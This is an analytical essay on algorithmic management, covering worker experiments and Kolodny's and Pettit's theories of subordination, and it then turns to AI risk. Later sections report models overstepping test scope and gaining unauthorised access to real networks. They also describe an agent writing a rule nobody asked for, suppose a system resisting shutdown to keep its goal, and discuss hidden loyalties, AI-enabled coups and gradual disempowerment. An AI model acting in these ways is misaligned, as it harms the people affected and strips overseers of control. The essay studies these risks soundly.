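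Few people have had such a manager, so these answers are mostly guesses about how it would feel. To see how people react in practice, Dong and colleagues hired 504 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker took a personality test of 100 questions, which lasted about 15 minutes, and would earn a $1.30 bonus if the manager decided they had taken it seriously. The researchers told 266 workers that an algorithm would decide and 238 that a researcher would. Both used the same three criteria, one of which was whether a worker had given nearly the same answer to everything. The next day 363 workers came back for the verdict, and the researchers deliberately gave half of them the wrong one.

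The manager's identity made almost no difference. The test was taken seriously by 63.9 per cent of the algorithm group and 64.3 per cent of the other group. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how much they enjoyed the test, how free they felt or whether they would do a similar one again. Workers who took the test seriously but lost the bonus through a manager's mistake thought this was unfair, to about the same degree whichever manager had made it.

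With 504 people, the study was large enough to have about a four in five chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation in effort or enjoyment. The result on seriousness was about 26 times more probable if the manager's identity made no difference than under the alternative the researchers tested. The comparison of wrongly punished workers is less reliable because there were only about a hundred of them.

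A larger problem is that these workers were barely managed. Nobody assigned them shifts or could dismiss them, and they never met the researcher, who was as remote as the algorithm. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) points out that experiments rarely recreate the pressure of having someone evaluate you in real time. The finding in its title is also a reason not to assume that nothing is wrong when workers are calm. If people accept lower pay from an AI manager without losing motivation, they are worse off even though they don't react.

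The algorithm in the Mechanical Turk experiment was a short script, not a language model. It was only a tool by Lazar's conditions, and the researchers had the power in both groups. So the experiment compared people who judged workers directly with people who judged them through software, and the workers didn't seem to care which they got. It doesn't show how people would react to a system with power of its own.

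### The same feedback under two labels

People seem to think that an algorithmic manager lowers their standing. Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic management diminishes status*, ran five preregistered studies in the United States. The table gives the average status that participants reported on a scale from 1 to 7. The last column, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between the averages, measured in standard deviations.

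| Study | Participants | Situation | Human manager | Algorithm | *d* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 229 full-time workers | Imagined that AI replaced their own boss | 5.14 | 4.67 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 203 adults without full-time work | Imagined a remote data job under each kind of manager | 4.69 | 4.21 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 203 adults | Imagined getting a new boss of one kind or the other | 4.21 | 3.92 | 0.28 |
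| 4 | 802 adults | Imagined that they or a colleague had taken a data job | 4.09 | 3.69 | about 0.33 |
| 5 | 202 adults | Did a real task for a manager | 3.63 | 3.17 | 0.33 |

These differences are modest, and the one in Study 3 narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A *d* of 0.33 means that if we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the human manager would report higher status about 59 times in 100. Lower status also didn't always put people off. When participants in Study 2 could choose which real job advertisements to see, 51 per cent asked for jobs with an algorithmic manager.

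Study 5 is the most informative because participants had a manager to react to. They invented names for a coffee shop in Los Angeles. The manager commented on the first attempt, asked for a better one and scored it out of 50. The top fifth were to receive a dollar. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, wrote all the feedback, but the researchers told half the participants that it came from a person. They made everyone wait 20 seconds for each reply, so that a person could plausibly have typed it.

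Since both groups had the same manager, any difference between them came from what they believed about the manager. The gap in status existed before the task (*d* = 0.32) and was just as large afterwards. People who thought their manager was an algorithm also felt that the company had treated them with less politeness, dignity and respect (*d* = 0.43), although GPT-3 had been no ruder to them. The gap in trust in the manager was no longer significant after the task, but the change was too small to show that experience had closed it.

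del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, review both sets of experiments and suggest that workers may adapt to AI managers in practice while concerns about status persist. They also describe an "empathy penalty", in which people find the same supportive message less empathetic if they think AI wrote it. The two experiments are easier to reconcile than they look. Dong and colleagues asked whether the procedure and the result were fair, while Jago and colleagues asked about status and respect. A worker could easily think that a program had scored her fairly and still feel that the company didn't think she was worth a manager's time.

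The wording of Study 5 supports this interpretation. It asked participants whether the company looked up to them, admired them and thought they had a high-status job, not whether they ranked below the algorithm. In Studies 3 and 4, people assumed that a job with an algorithmic manager was simpler, and those who thought the job simpler tended to give it lower status. (Jago and colleagues acknowledge that the lower status could instead have made the job seem simpler.) So people seem to have felt slighted by the firm that gave them an algorithmic manager, or by anyone who would think less of their job because of it. That fits the by-proxy view better than the idea that they felt inferior to a program.

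The experiment is still informative even though it used GPT-3, because it compared two labels on the same feedback. But what those labels mean to people has changed. Jago and colleagues ran Study 5 before the release of ChatGPT, when most people had never talked to a language model and might well have assumed that an algorithm could supervise only simple work. Someone who has since watched a model write software may not assume this, so the loss of status could now be smaller. Two comments on a coffee shop's name also can't show what it is like to spend months under an agent like Luna, which wrote the staff handbook and decided who worked on Saturday. Repeating Study 5 with a current model would be inexpensive and would at least show whether the label still matters.

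### Does software take the blame?

People who read about other workers' cases seem to blame a firm less for what a machine does than for what a person does. This is surprising if workers are offended by a firm that puts a machine over them, because we might then expect them to blame the firm for what the machine does. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023), by Yochanan Bigman and colleagues, reports eight studies, mainly about companies that discriminated against women in hiring. Participants were less outraged if an algorithm had discriminated than if a person had, and less likely to hold the company responsible or legally liable. They also gave companies less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality.

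This seems to be because people doubted that an algorithm was prejudiced, and prejudice is a large part of what makes discrimination outrageous. That is a good reason not to be angry with the program, but it isn't a reason to blame the company less. A manager who rejects women out of contempt has a vice that the program lacks, but a company that screens 10,000 applicants without checking the results has been careless on a much larger scale. Disparate impact law, which Derek Mobley is using against Workday, applies regardless of motive, but motive still affects how angry the public gets. A company may therefore lose in court and still keep more of its reputation than it would have if a named manager had made the same decisions.

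Victims may react differently from people who read about them. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi, 2026) studies how members of legally protected groups respond to businesses whose algorithms discriminate. It suggests that they may put up with the treatment because they have come to see themselves as inferior, or push back because they feel that someone is restricting their freedom. The Mechanical Turk workers who wrongly lost their bonus were no more forgiving of the algorithm than of the researcher. This is weak evidence against the idea that using an algorithm provides a shield from blame, since the workers lost only $1.30 and nobody had discriminated against them.

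Software could therefore protect a firm from the public more than from its own staff. This would still help the firm, because workers who want a rule changed often need customers, journalists or voters to be angry on their behalf.

### Is it better not to have to read the boss's mood?

Sparks and Jayaram are more optimistic than the arguments so far, which found a loss for workers or at best no change. They argue that people can be freer when a machine replaces an official's will and, under the right conditions, more equal too. The rule of law already aims at this. A written rule on who gets a permit protects an applicant from a clerk who dislikes her. A program that applies the rule also removes the clerk, so she no longer has to treat him as her superior.

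Their argument is about government, but part of it also applies to work. An employee who wants Friday off needn't worry that the rota program will give the day to a colleague out of favouritism, as a human manager might.

*Freedom under algorithms* (2025) treats the same change as a loss. It starts from the idea that we are free when we can shape our lives through our choices, and argues that this is possible only if we can reasonably foresee their results. Someone might always order the healthiest dish in a restaurant and always get a random one. She can order whatever she likes, but her choices are useless to her. The article argues that workers under algorithms are in a similar position for two reasons.

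Trained systems that cope well with new situations also tend to be harder to predict, and explanations of their decisions generally come afterwards, when the system may already have changed. Couriers interviewed for one article often described decisions as random. The article also cites a survey of 810 Uber and Lyft drivers, two-thirds of whom had lost access to their accounts, at least temporarily. The drivers therefore have a lot to fear, but the survey doesn't show how many of them could have predicted losing access.

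The second reason is social, and it is why the article treats a machine as a different kind of boss, not just a less predictable one. We learn to predict people by growing up among them. A worker can imagine herself in her manager's place, compare notes with colleagues, and tell from his tone that she is close to a warning. If he is having a bad day, she can wait until tomorrow to ask for time off. One Amazon Flex courier brought back about a dozen parcels on his first shift because it was too late to ring people's doorbells. He expected some slack as a beginner, but he learned from the replies that Amazon expected him to deliver every parcel, whatever the circumstances.

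Both sides can therefore agree that a worker can't read a program's mood but disagree about whether this makes her better off. Sparks and Jayaram see having to study another person's moods as part of being at his mercy, while *Freedom under algorithms* treats reading those moods as one of the few protections that a person in that position has. I think each is right about a different kind of change. A worker no longer needs that protection if the firm replaces her moody manager with a fixed rule that everyone can read. But if the firm replaces him with a system that is just as free to surprise her, she faces the same danger without that protection.

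While the invented delivery firm used a published cut-off of 0.70, the courier with a score of 0.726 could work out on Sunday evening that she would keep her account on Monday. No human manager would have been as easy to predict. Once a trained model began to move the cut-off, she couldn't have worked this out, however well she understood her colleagues, her managers and human nature. So a machine boss can make decisions easier for workers to foresee than a human boss would, or much harder, depending on how the firm designs it.

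The article's evidence has a related weakness. It compares couriers who were independent contractors under an app with employees who had human managers, but the employees also had a union and could go to an employment tribunal. One of them said the union dealt with minor disputes every week. Some of their security must have come from these institutions rather than from having a human manager. If the Flex courier had had a union representative, he might have been given leeway even under the same software.

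Language models also complicate the claim that algorithms can't take social norms into account, because they learn from human writing, in which people often ask for some slack on their first day. Luna accepted this kind of appeal so readily that it excused most of a worker's late arrivals. Its staff could reason with it, and probably guessed correctly that it would say yes. But its owner could install a different model overnight, and what the staff had learned might no longer apply, whereas a human manager's character usually changes more slowly.

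Sparks and Jayaram acknowledge that freedom and equality might depend on having a valuable relationship with the people in power, not only on the absence of a bad one. On that view, a worker could lose something even under a perfectly predictable program, because a good manager may notice that the worker is ready for a harder job, or be embarrassed to have treated her badly. It is less clear whether she has any claim to such a relationship, and plenty of people would happily swap a manager who takes an interest in them for one who leaves them alone.

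### Inferior to whom?

The philosopher Niko Kolodny offers another explanation of what is wrong with having a boss. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that each of us has a claim not to be set beneath another person. Pettit replies in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) on behalf of the neorepublicans, who think the basic wrong is being subject to a power one can't control.

According to Pettit's summary, Kolodny thinks one person can be subordinate to another because the other has power over her, has more power than she does over third parties, or gets more respect for no good reason. The inequality must also show in how they relate to each other. The stronger person uses or enjoys the power, or the weaker one fears it or feels grateful when it isn't used. Kolodny doesn't object to all such inequalities. They matter less if they are brief, affect only a small part of life or are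 easy to escape. For example, people wouldn't compare a film extra to a servant, even if she has to obey the director all day.

Only individual human beings can be socially superior or inferior to one another. Kolodny considers it "a kind of category mistake" to rank a person below a collective body, and Pettit agrees. A farmer can be the social inferior of a duchess, but it makes no sense to call him the inferior of Denmark. A citizen can still complain of being subordinate to the state because, as Kolodny says, the state "is, when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people", and the citizen may be subordinate to the officials who make its decisions.

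Domination doesn't have this restriction, since group agents such as firms and states can dominate people. A person can also be dominated without noticing. Someone who learns years later that her employer could have dismissed her for her political opinions was dominated all along.

Pettit's main objection is that Kolodny makes the problem too easy to solve without changing anyone's power. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If subordination were the only problem, Torvald could solve it by being kind and regretting his legal advantages. Nora could also solve it by refusing to be submissive, which suggests she is partly to blame if she doesn't. Pettit thinks she needs a change in the law, because without one she still depends on Torvald's goodwill. The café owner who could dismiss staff at any time, but never has, is in Torvald's position.

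Kolodny has accused neorepublicans of worrying about mere possibilities. Pettit answers by distinguishing someone who can interfere with you from the possibility that such a person will turn up. An employee who could lose her job tomorrow is under somebody's power now, but one with a secure contract isn't, even if a future government might abolish such contracts.

### If the software is the firm's proxy

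Pettit doesn't discuss management software in the paper, so applying the two theories to it requires inferences that neither philosopher has endorsed. The theories are easier to apply when a firm keeps effective control of its program.

On both Pettit's theory and Muldoon and Raekstad's, the firm dominates the courier even if she doesn't know who set the cut-off. Replacing her supervisor with software could reduce the number of people who can interfere with her, but the firm would still dominate her.

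On Kolodny's theory, a worker can't be inferior to the firm or to the program, but she may be inferior to the people who make the firm's decisions, such as the operations manager who can close her account. How serious this is depends partly on how easily she could leave. If she depends on one app for her rent, her subordination is much less limited than the film extra's.

A program can also hide these people from her, much as talk of "the algorithm" hid the agency managers' demands from the Chinese live-streamers. If subordination has to show in how people relate to each other, a firm could apparently reduce it by keeping its managers out of sight. It seems implausible that this would make workers more equal. Kolodny could reply that the managers still use their power and perhaps enjoy it, and that a worker can feel inferior to people whose names she doesn't know. But Pettit's theory handles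 the case more easily, because under it what the streamers noticed doesn't matter.

Kolodny's theory fits the experiments better. People who believed that a company had put an algorithm in charge of them thought the company respected them less than people who believed it had put a person in charge. This is much closer to a complaint about standing lower than other people for no good reason. It isn't obviously a complaint about domination, since the company had the same power over both groups. If a supermarket gave its office staff human managers and its shelf-stackers a program, the shelf-stackers could object to the contrast even if the program treated them perfectly.

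### If the boss really is a machine

The two theories differ more in the case of the 300 warehouses, where nobody can reliably correct, overrule or replace the system. If it makes no sense to rank a person below a country, it presumably makes no sense to rank her below a scheduling system. Kolodny's theory then implies that the system is not the packer's superior, however much power it has. She might even have fewer superiors than before, because no manager can now order her about. She could still complain that other people look down on her for working under a machine, but her complaint would be against those people, not the system.

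Pettit's theory may allow that the system dominates her, since the warehouse system seems to meet his definition of an agent. Much like List's, that definition requires only that something reliably pursue a goal, guided by its representations of the world. Kolodny describes neorepublicans as worrying about the will of any "collective or artificial person", and Pettit accepts this, but the phrase doesn't settle whether software counts, because "artificial person" is an old term for bodies such as states and companies.

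To dominate someone, an agent must also be able to interfere more or less at will. Pettit distinguishes agents that make plans for situations nobody anticipated from those that only carry out ready-made plans. Drivers who follow the rules of the road together avoid collisions, but they can't together decide to attack cyclists, because they have no shared plan for doing so. Similarly, a program that can only close accounts below 0.75 can't single out a particular courier, though whoever can change that threshold can. An agent like Luna, which saw a worker on a phone and wrote a new rule about it, can make plans. If nobody could overrule such an agent, it would be much harder to deny that it had the kind of power Pettit has in mind.

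Pettit adds that dominators must know about their power. Someone who doesn't realise he could interfere isn't, strictly speaking, able to. A system might meet this requirement if it represents that cutting a packer's hours will change what she does, and uses this in its planning. But if knowledge requires consciousness, Pettit's theory might exclude every existing system. He doesn't say whether knowledge requires consciousness, but his definition of an agent mentions only representations and control, which suggests that it doesn't.

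His test for freedom fits machines less well. He thinks people are secure enough if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The packer has good reason to fear the system, but it is hard to say what looking it in the eye as an equal would involve. Perhaps this is where Kolodny is right that a relation between people is missing. But if the packer can't get a day off for a funeral, learning that no human being outranks her seems little consolation.

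She may also have nobody to blame, if the people who installed the system have left and the current directors can't change it. Pettit argues that she can still have a complaint. A complaint requires someone who can put things right, not an offender, and often the state is the only candidate. It could, for example, pay for a replacement system that the company can't afford, or support the packers while the warehouses close.

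## Why does the answer matter for arguments about AI risk?

The 300 warehouses are invented, but some people expect real workplaces to end up like them, and eventually whole societies. As evidence, they may point to the couriers and warehouse workers who already take orders from software. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many people already obey software at work.
2. Software will become more capable, and firms will hand it more of the work of managing.
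3. So more people will obey software, in more of what they do.
4. So people will come to be ruled by AI.

The first three steps are plausible, although people disagree about how fast the second will happen. The fourth does not follow from them, because it uses "obeying software" in a different sense. A courier who takes a job because refusing would lower her score is obeying software, but she is serving the delivery firm's goals. To be ruled by AI, she would have to be serving the system's own goals, or at least goals that no human chose.

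During the twentieth century, soldiers came to receive more and more of their orders by radio, and nobody concludes that radios now command armies. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a radio can't compose an order, whereas Luna, the agent at Andon Market, wrote a rule about phones that nobody had asked for. But it does show that the argument needs another premise between the third step and the fourth, such as this one:

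- Some of these systems will pursue goals that no human chose, and nobody will have effective control of them.

This premise makes the argument much stronger, but it is the part people disagree about, and studying couriers does little to show whether it is true. The first three steps do help us judge how much harm would follow if it were. With a program that plans routes for 12 couriers, the harm would be a week of disrupted deliveries for a few restaurants, but with a system that ran most of a country's warehouses, shops might run out of food.

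### Obedient systems in a few hands

On the by-proxy view, people remain in charge. Whether that should reassure anyone depends on who those people are and what could stop them.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, consider how a small group could use AI to seize power over a country. Past attempts have needed the help of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems can do the work of those people, a leader no longer has to win them over. Davidson and colleagues are concerned about systems built to be loyal to one leader, systems with deliberately hidden loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the most capable systems.

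People are better protected from wrongdoing when it requires many others' help. Suppose a chain with 300 shops wants every branch to trim paid minutes from its staff's timesheets, which is illegal. If each human manager has a 1 per cent chance of reporting this, and they decide independently, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one will (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the chain replaces them with 300 copies of an AI model that has a 1 per cent chance of refusing, and all the copies react alike, the chance that anyone objects falls to 1 per cent. Copies don't always react alike, as Andon Labs found when it replayed the dismissal, so the actual chance would probably be between the two.

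The software in this example does exactly what its owner wants. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that misuse in general may also begin with a system that works as intended. How serious the danger is depends on who can instruct the systems, whether the systems would carry out an illegal order, and whether anyone outside the organisation would find out.

Amazon's and Uber's software lets a fairly small number of people set terms for a very large number of others. That is far less power than a coup would give them, because both companies still answer to institutions they don't control. A Dutch court could penalise Uber for being slow to explain its decisions to drivers, for instance, whereas a group that had seized a country could ignore such a court or replace its judges.

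### Goals that nobody chose

The other danger is misalignment, in which an AI system acts on goals its developers and users didn't intend. Judging this danger requires different evidence: what a system does when it seems to be unobserved, whether its behaviour changes in unfamiliar situations, and whether it could evade people who tried to correct it. A survey of how many firms use scheduling software doesn't provide this evidence.

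Some of the evidence comes from companies that build the models, such as Anthropic, whose *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the danger from its own models is low. Among other things, the report claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (abilities that would help them act unnoticed), that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in several of the cases where a model was misaligned. According to a blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

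Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

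The reasons the risk is low matter more for the future than the verdict that it is low. If it is low mainly because the model's capabilities are limited, a more capable model could raise it even with the same training and safeguards.

The review has its own limits. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, so they assessed the company's argument without testing its models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions didn't change during the company's review.

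METR had much more access for a second assessment, which covered AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This makes the first review's reasoning look less durable, because the limits that keep models safe may not last long if models help to build their successors.

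### Overstepping on the way to a goal

Models have already done things nobody asked for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the AI Security Institute, a British government body, asked a model called Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general releases. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

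The testers chose the model's goal, which was to get the data, but not how the model went about it. In this respect the model resembled a courier who rides on the pavement to deliver on time, and the scheduler that filled its rota by making offers only to people who never refused. These runs are good evidence that a capable system may overstep its instructions while pursuing an assigned goal, but weaker evidence that it would replace that goal with another.

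The gap between the two may be narrower than it looks. Sienicki and Sienicki set out a well-known argument that more resources, or being left running, could help a system achieve almost any goal, so a system might seek them without valuing them for their own sake. A scheduler whose only goal was a full rota could, in principle, have a reason to prevent a manager from switching it off. They add that whether this happens depends on the system and its constraints, so we can't assume that every capable system will resist correction.

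It can also be hard to tell bad goals from bad circumstances. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. According to a list of criticisms reproduced by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back.

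The misconfiguration explains how Claude could reach real systems. If Claude believed it was in a simulation, its actions are weak evidence of whether it would knowingly harm anyone. But investigators have to find out what Claude believed, and they can't determine that from the misconfiguration alone. The misconfiguration also doesn't explain the British tests, where the internet connection was deliberate.

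The investigation itself shows how hard it has become for a developer to know what its models are doing. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of the models' activity and found three of the incidents, but it had missed a set of records that contained the fourth. It then searched 481 million records, and a first scan picked out 9.2 million for closer examination. At a minute each, one person would need more than 75 years of full-time work to review them, so Anthropic had Claude do it. The wider search found no other cases of similar or worse severity, which is reassuring to the extent that Claude can reliably judge the behavior of Claude models.

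### How one danger could lead to the other

A firm that starts with obedient software could end up with software it can't control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how whole societies might lose control in this way without any AI system seizing power. Firms and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over that work, people lose the influence that came with being needed, and organisations that keep relying on people lose ground to those that don't.

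LogisticsCorp's warehouse workers lost influence in a similar way once the company had its sensor data and no longer needed their co-operation, though management was in control throughout. Kulveit and colleagues worry that managers could eventually end up in the same position as the workers.

Suppose a chain runs its warehouses with an AI system and keeps 60 people who could take over if it failed. Each costs €50,000 a year, or €3 million in total, and in most years they have nothing to do. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the system will start doing something the chain doesn't want, and the chain would then lose €100 million without these people, the expected loss from not having them is €2 million a year. A finance director who looked only at the chain's accounts would therefore let them go.

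Suppose a rival has already let its standby workers go, and its costs are €3 million a year lower. If the risk of a failure is 2 per cent a year, the rival has an 82 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one, and until one happens it will look better run. The first chain's directors may understand the risk and still find it hard to explain to investors why they are paying 60 people to wait. After ten years, even a director who wanted to bring the workers back might find that nobody remembers how to run a warehouse by hand.

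So far the chain has only become dependent on the system, which may still do what its owner wants even if nobody can replace it. The second danger also requires the system to pursue a goal that nobody wants. The engineers may have specified the goal badly from the start, as with the scheduler, or circumstances may change. A system told to keep delivery costs down might serve everyone well until fuel becomes scarce, then start cutting off remote villages. People once chose that goal, but if they no longer want it and can't change it, they are in much the same position as if they had never chosen it.

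Sienicki and Sienicki divide the route to permanent disempowerment into three stages: AI takes over important decisions, people lose meaningful influence, and then they lose any realistic way to regain it. They say each stage needs its own argument. Evidence that managers have handed over their rotas supports the first stage but doesn't show whether they could take the rotas back.

An attempted coup could let misaligned AI take power much faster. One commenter under *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argues that people who tried to seize power with AI would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power themselves, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use other people to control it. If so, a dictator who replaced his generals with AI might lose the only people who could have helped him resist it.

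Competition affects the companies that build AI as well as those that use it. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that it pushes every leading developer to spend too little on safety, because "the cost of falling behind is too high". He left Anthropic to join METR, so he has seen these pressures firsthand but also has a stake in outside scrutiny. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a company at the front can raise the standard for the whole industry by showing how to build AI responsibly. He lists measures that lost Anthropic business, including strict safeguards against biological weapons. Both could be right about different measures, since a company may accept one costly safeguard and still be unwilling to fall a year behind.

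### Will controlling AI become people's job?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. They distinguish between AI methods, the applications that companies build with them, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Methods can improve quickly while adoption stays slow. They also expect control to remain mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of people's work to consist of controlling AI.

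On this view, the kind of work done by the 60 people in the warehouse example will last, and most jobs will gradually turn into it. Firms also have a commercial reason to pay for this work, since a system that behaves unpredictably costs them money. Andon Labs' shop offers some support, because it was losing money and people at the lab had to step in when Luna managed badly.

The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay has significant flaws and plays down how much superintelligent AI could change. Narayanan and Kapoor don't mean their picture of people controlling AI to apply to superintelligence, which they consider incoherent as usually conceived. This is probably the main disagreement between the two sides. Someone who expects AI systems that can outwit their supervisors won't be reassured that many people will have jobs supervising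 them.

The disagreement about speed may matter less than it seems. Slow adoption gives firms and governments time to notice and correct problems. But the warehouse chain lost its reserve staff through ten years of sensible-looking savings, and a slow loss of skill is easier to overlook than a fast one. Control depends on whether firms keep paying people who can intervene, and whether those people can still follow what the system does. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to expect both where failures are frequent and expensive for the firm, but those reasons are weaker where failures are rare or mostly harm others.

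### Remedies for each danger

A remedy that limits a ruthless owner may do nothing about a system with the wrong goals.

| Remedy | If a few people rule through AI | If a system acts on goals nobody chose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers own the firm or vote on its rules | Helps, because more people set the goals | Helps only if the members can correct the system |
| Unions or works councils bargain over the system | Helps | Helps mainly before the firm comes to depend on it |
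| Courts hold the firm liable | Helps while the firm has to obey the courts | Helps if it makes the firm keep control |
| Developers make the system carry out its owner's wishes more exactly | Can make things worse | Helps |
| The firm keeps staff who can take over | Helps, because they can refuse orders | Helps |
| Several independent parties can inspect and stop the system | Helps | Helps |

Suppose 10,000 couriers buy their platform and discover that nobody can correct its dispatch system. Even if they vote unanimously for longer breaks, the system will keep scheduling short ones. As owners, they have the right to decide how it runs but no way to carry out their decisions. Now suppose a developer makes the system do exactly what its owner wants, then sells it to a man who wants to get rid of every courier who has joined a union. The couriers would have been better off with the earlier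 version, which followed its owner's wishes less reliably.

It therefore matters what developers align a system with. A system that follows its owner's wishes in everything avoids the second danger but exposes people to the first. One that refuses clearly illegal orders offers some of the protection that the 300 human managers gave, but it might also refuse when it shouldn't. A partial answer is to build a system that can decline an order but does nothing to stop people from correcting it or switching it off. A manager who won't falsify timesheets but leaves quietly when head office dismisses her similarly protects the staff without trying to take control of the shop.

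The power to stop a system can be shared more widely than the power to direct it, just as any passenger on a train can pull the emergency cord but only the driver can drive. If a single executive holds both powers, the firm may be protected from its software while everyone else remains exposed to the executive. A works council or regulator that could suspend a system, but not use it for its own purposes, would offer some protection against both dangers. It would also sometimes suspend the system needlessly, and a warehouse that stops for a day loses money, so the parties would have to agree on when to use the power.

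Tests for hidden goals may serve both purposes as well. A system secretly loyal to its developer's chief executive and a system with a hidden goal of its own would both behave well under observation and differently when they had an opportunity. An inspector who found such behaviour would have reason to withdraw the system before knowing whose goal it served. One reason to want inspectors who don't work for the developer is that the person who hid the loyalty might otherwise commission the test.

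Liability is usually a remedy for the first danger, but it can help with the second if it comes early enough. Suppose a failure at the warehouse chain would also cost packers €80 million in lost wages, and the 60 reserve staff could prevent the whole loss. If the law makes the chain compensate the packers, its expected loss without those staff rises from €2 million a year to €3.6 million (2 per cent of €180 million), and keeping them for €3 million becomes worthwhile. The same rule would apply to its rival, which would no longer gain by cutting its own reserve staff. But if a failure would bankrupt the chain anyway, the extra €80 million changes nothing for its owners, so the law would have to require the chain to carry insurance or to keep the staff.

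Keeping such people is useful only if they can do the job. A chain could find out by turning the system off for one quiet Tuesday each month and letting them run the warehouses. The drill would cost money, and the first one might go badly. But a union would learn what it could safely demand, and the directors would learn whether they still have a choice about using the system.

### What couriers and owners can't prove

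Anyone who treats platform work as proof that machines already rule people has taken the fourth step of the argument without supplying the missing premise. A driver with 15 seconds to accept a trip is under heavy pressure, which reaches him through a program. But if Uber decided to give drivers 30 seconds, the program would apply the new limit. As long as a system follows such changes, the driver's hardship is evidence about Uber and its market. Blaming a machine could also lead him to campaign for safer AI when he needs a union or a better law.

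Conversely, the fact that people own AI doesn't mean it can't come to rule anyone. The directors of the 300 warehouses owned their system but didn't have effective control of it. Even a careful owner can miss a problem. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed that a gap in the company's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous uses, had gone unnoticed for eleven months, although Anthropic owned both the models and the classifiers throughout.

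Owners' control so far is also weak evidence that they will keep it, because every system that people have lost control of was under control until then. METR's reviewers attributed the low risk from models as of July 2026 mainly to what those models couldn't yet do, so someone would have to reassess the risk for each more capable model.
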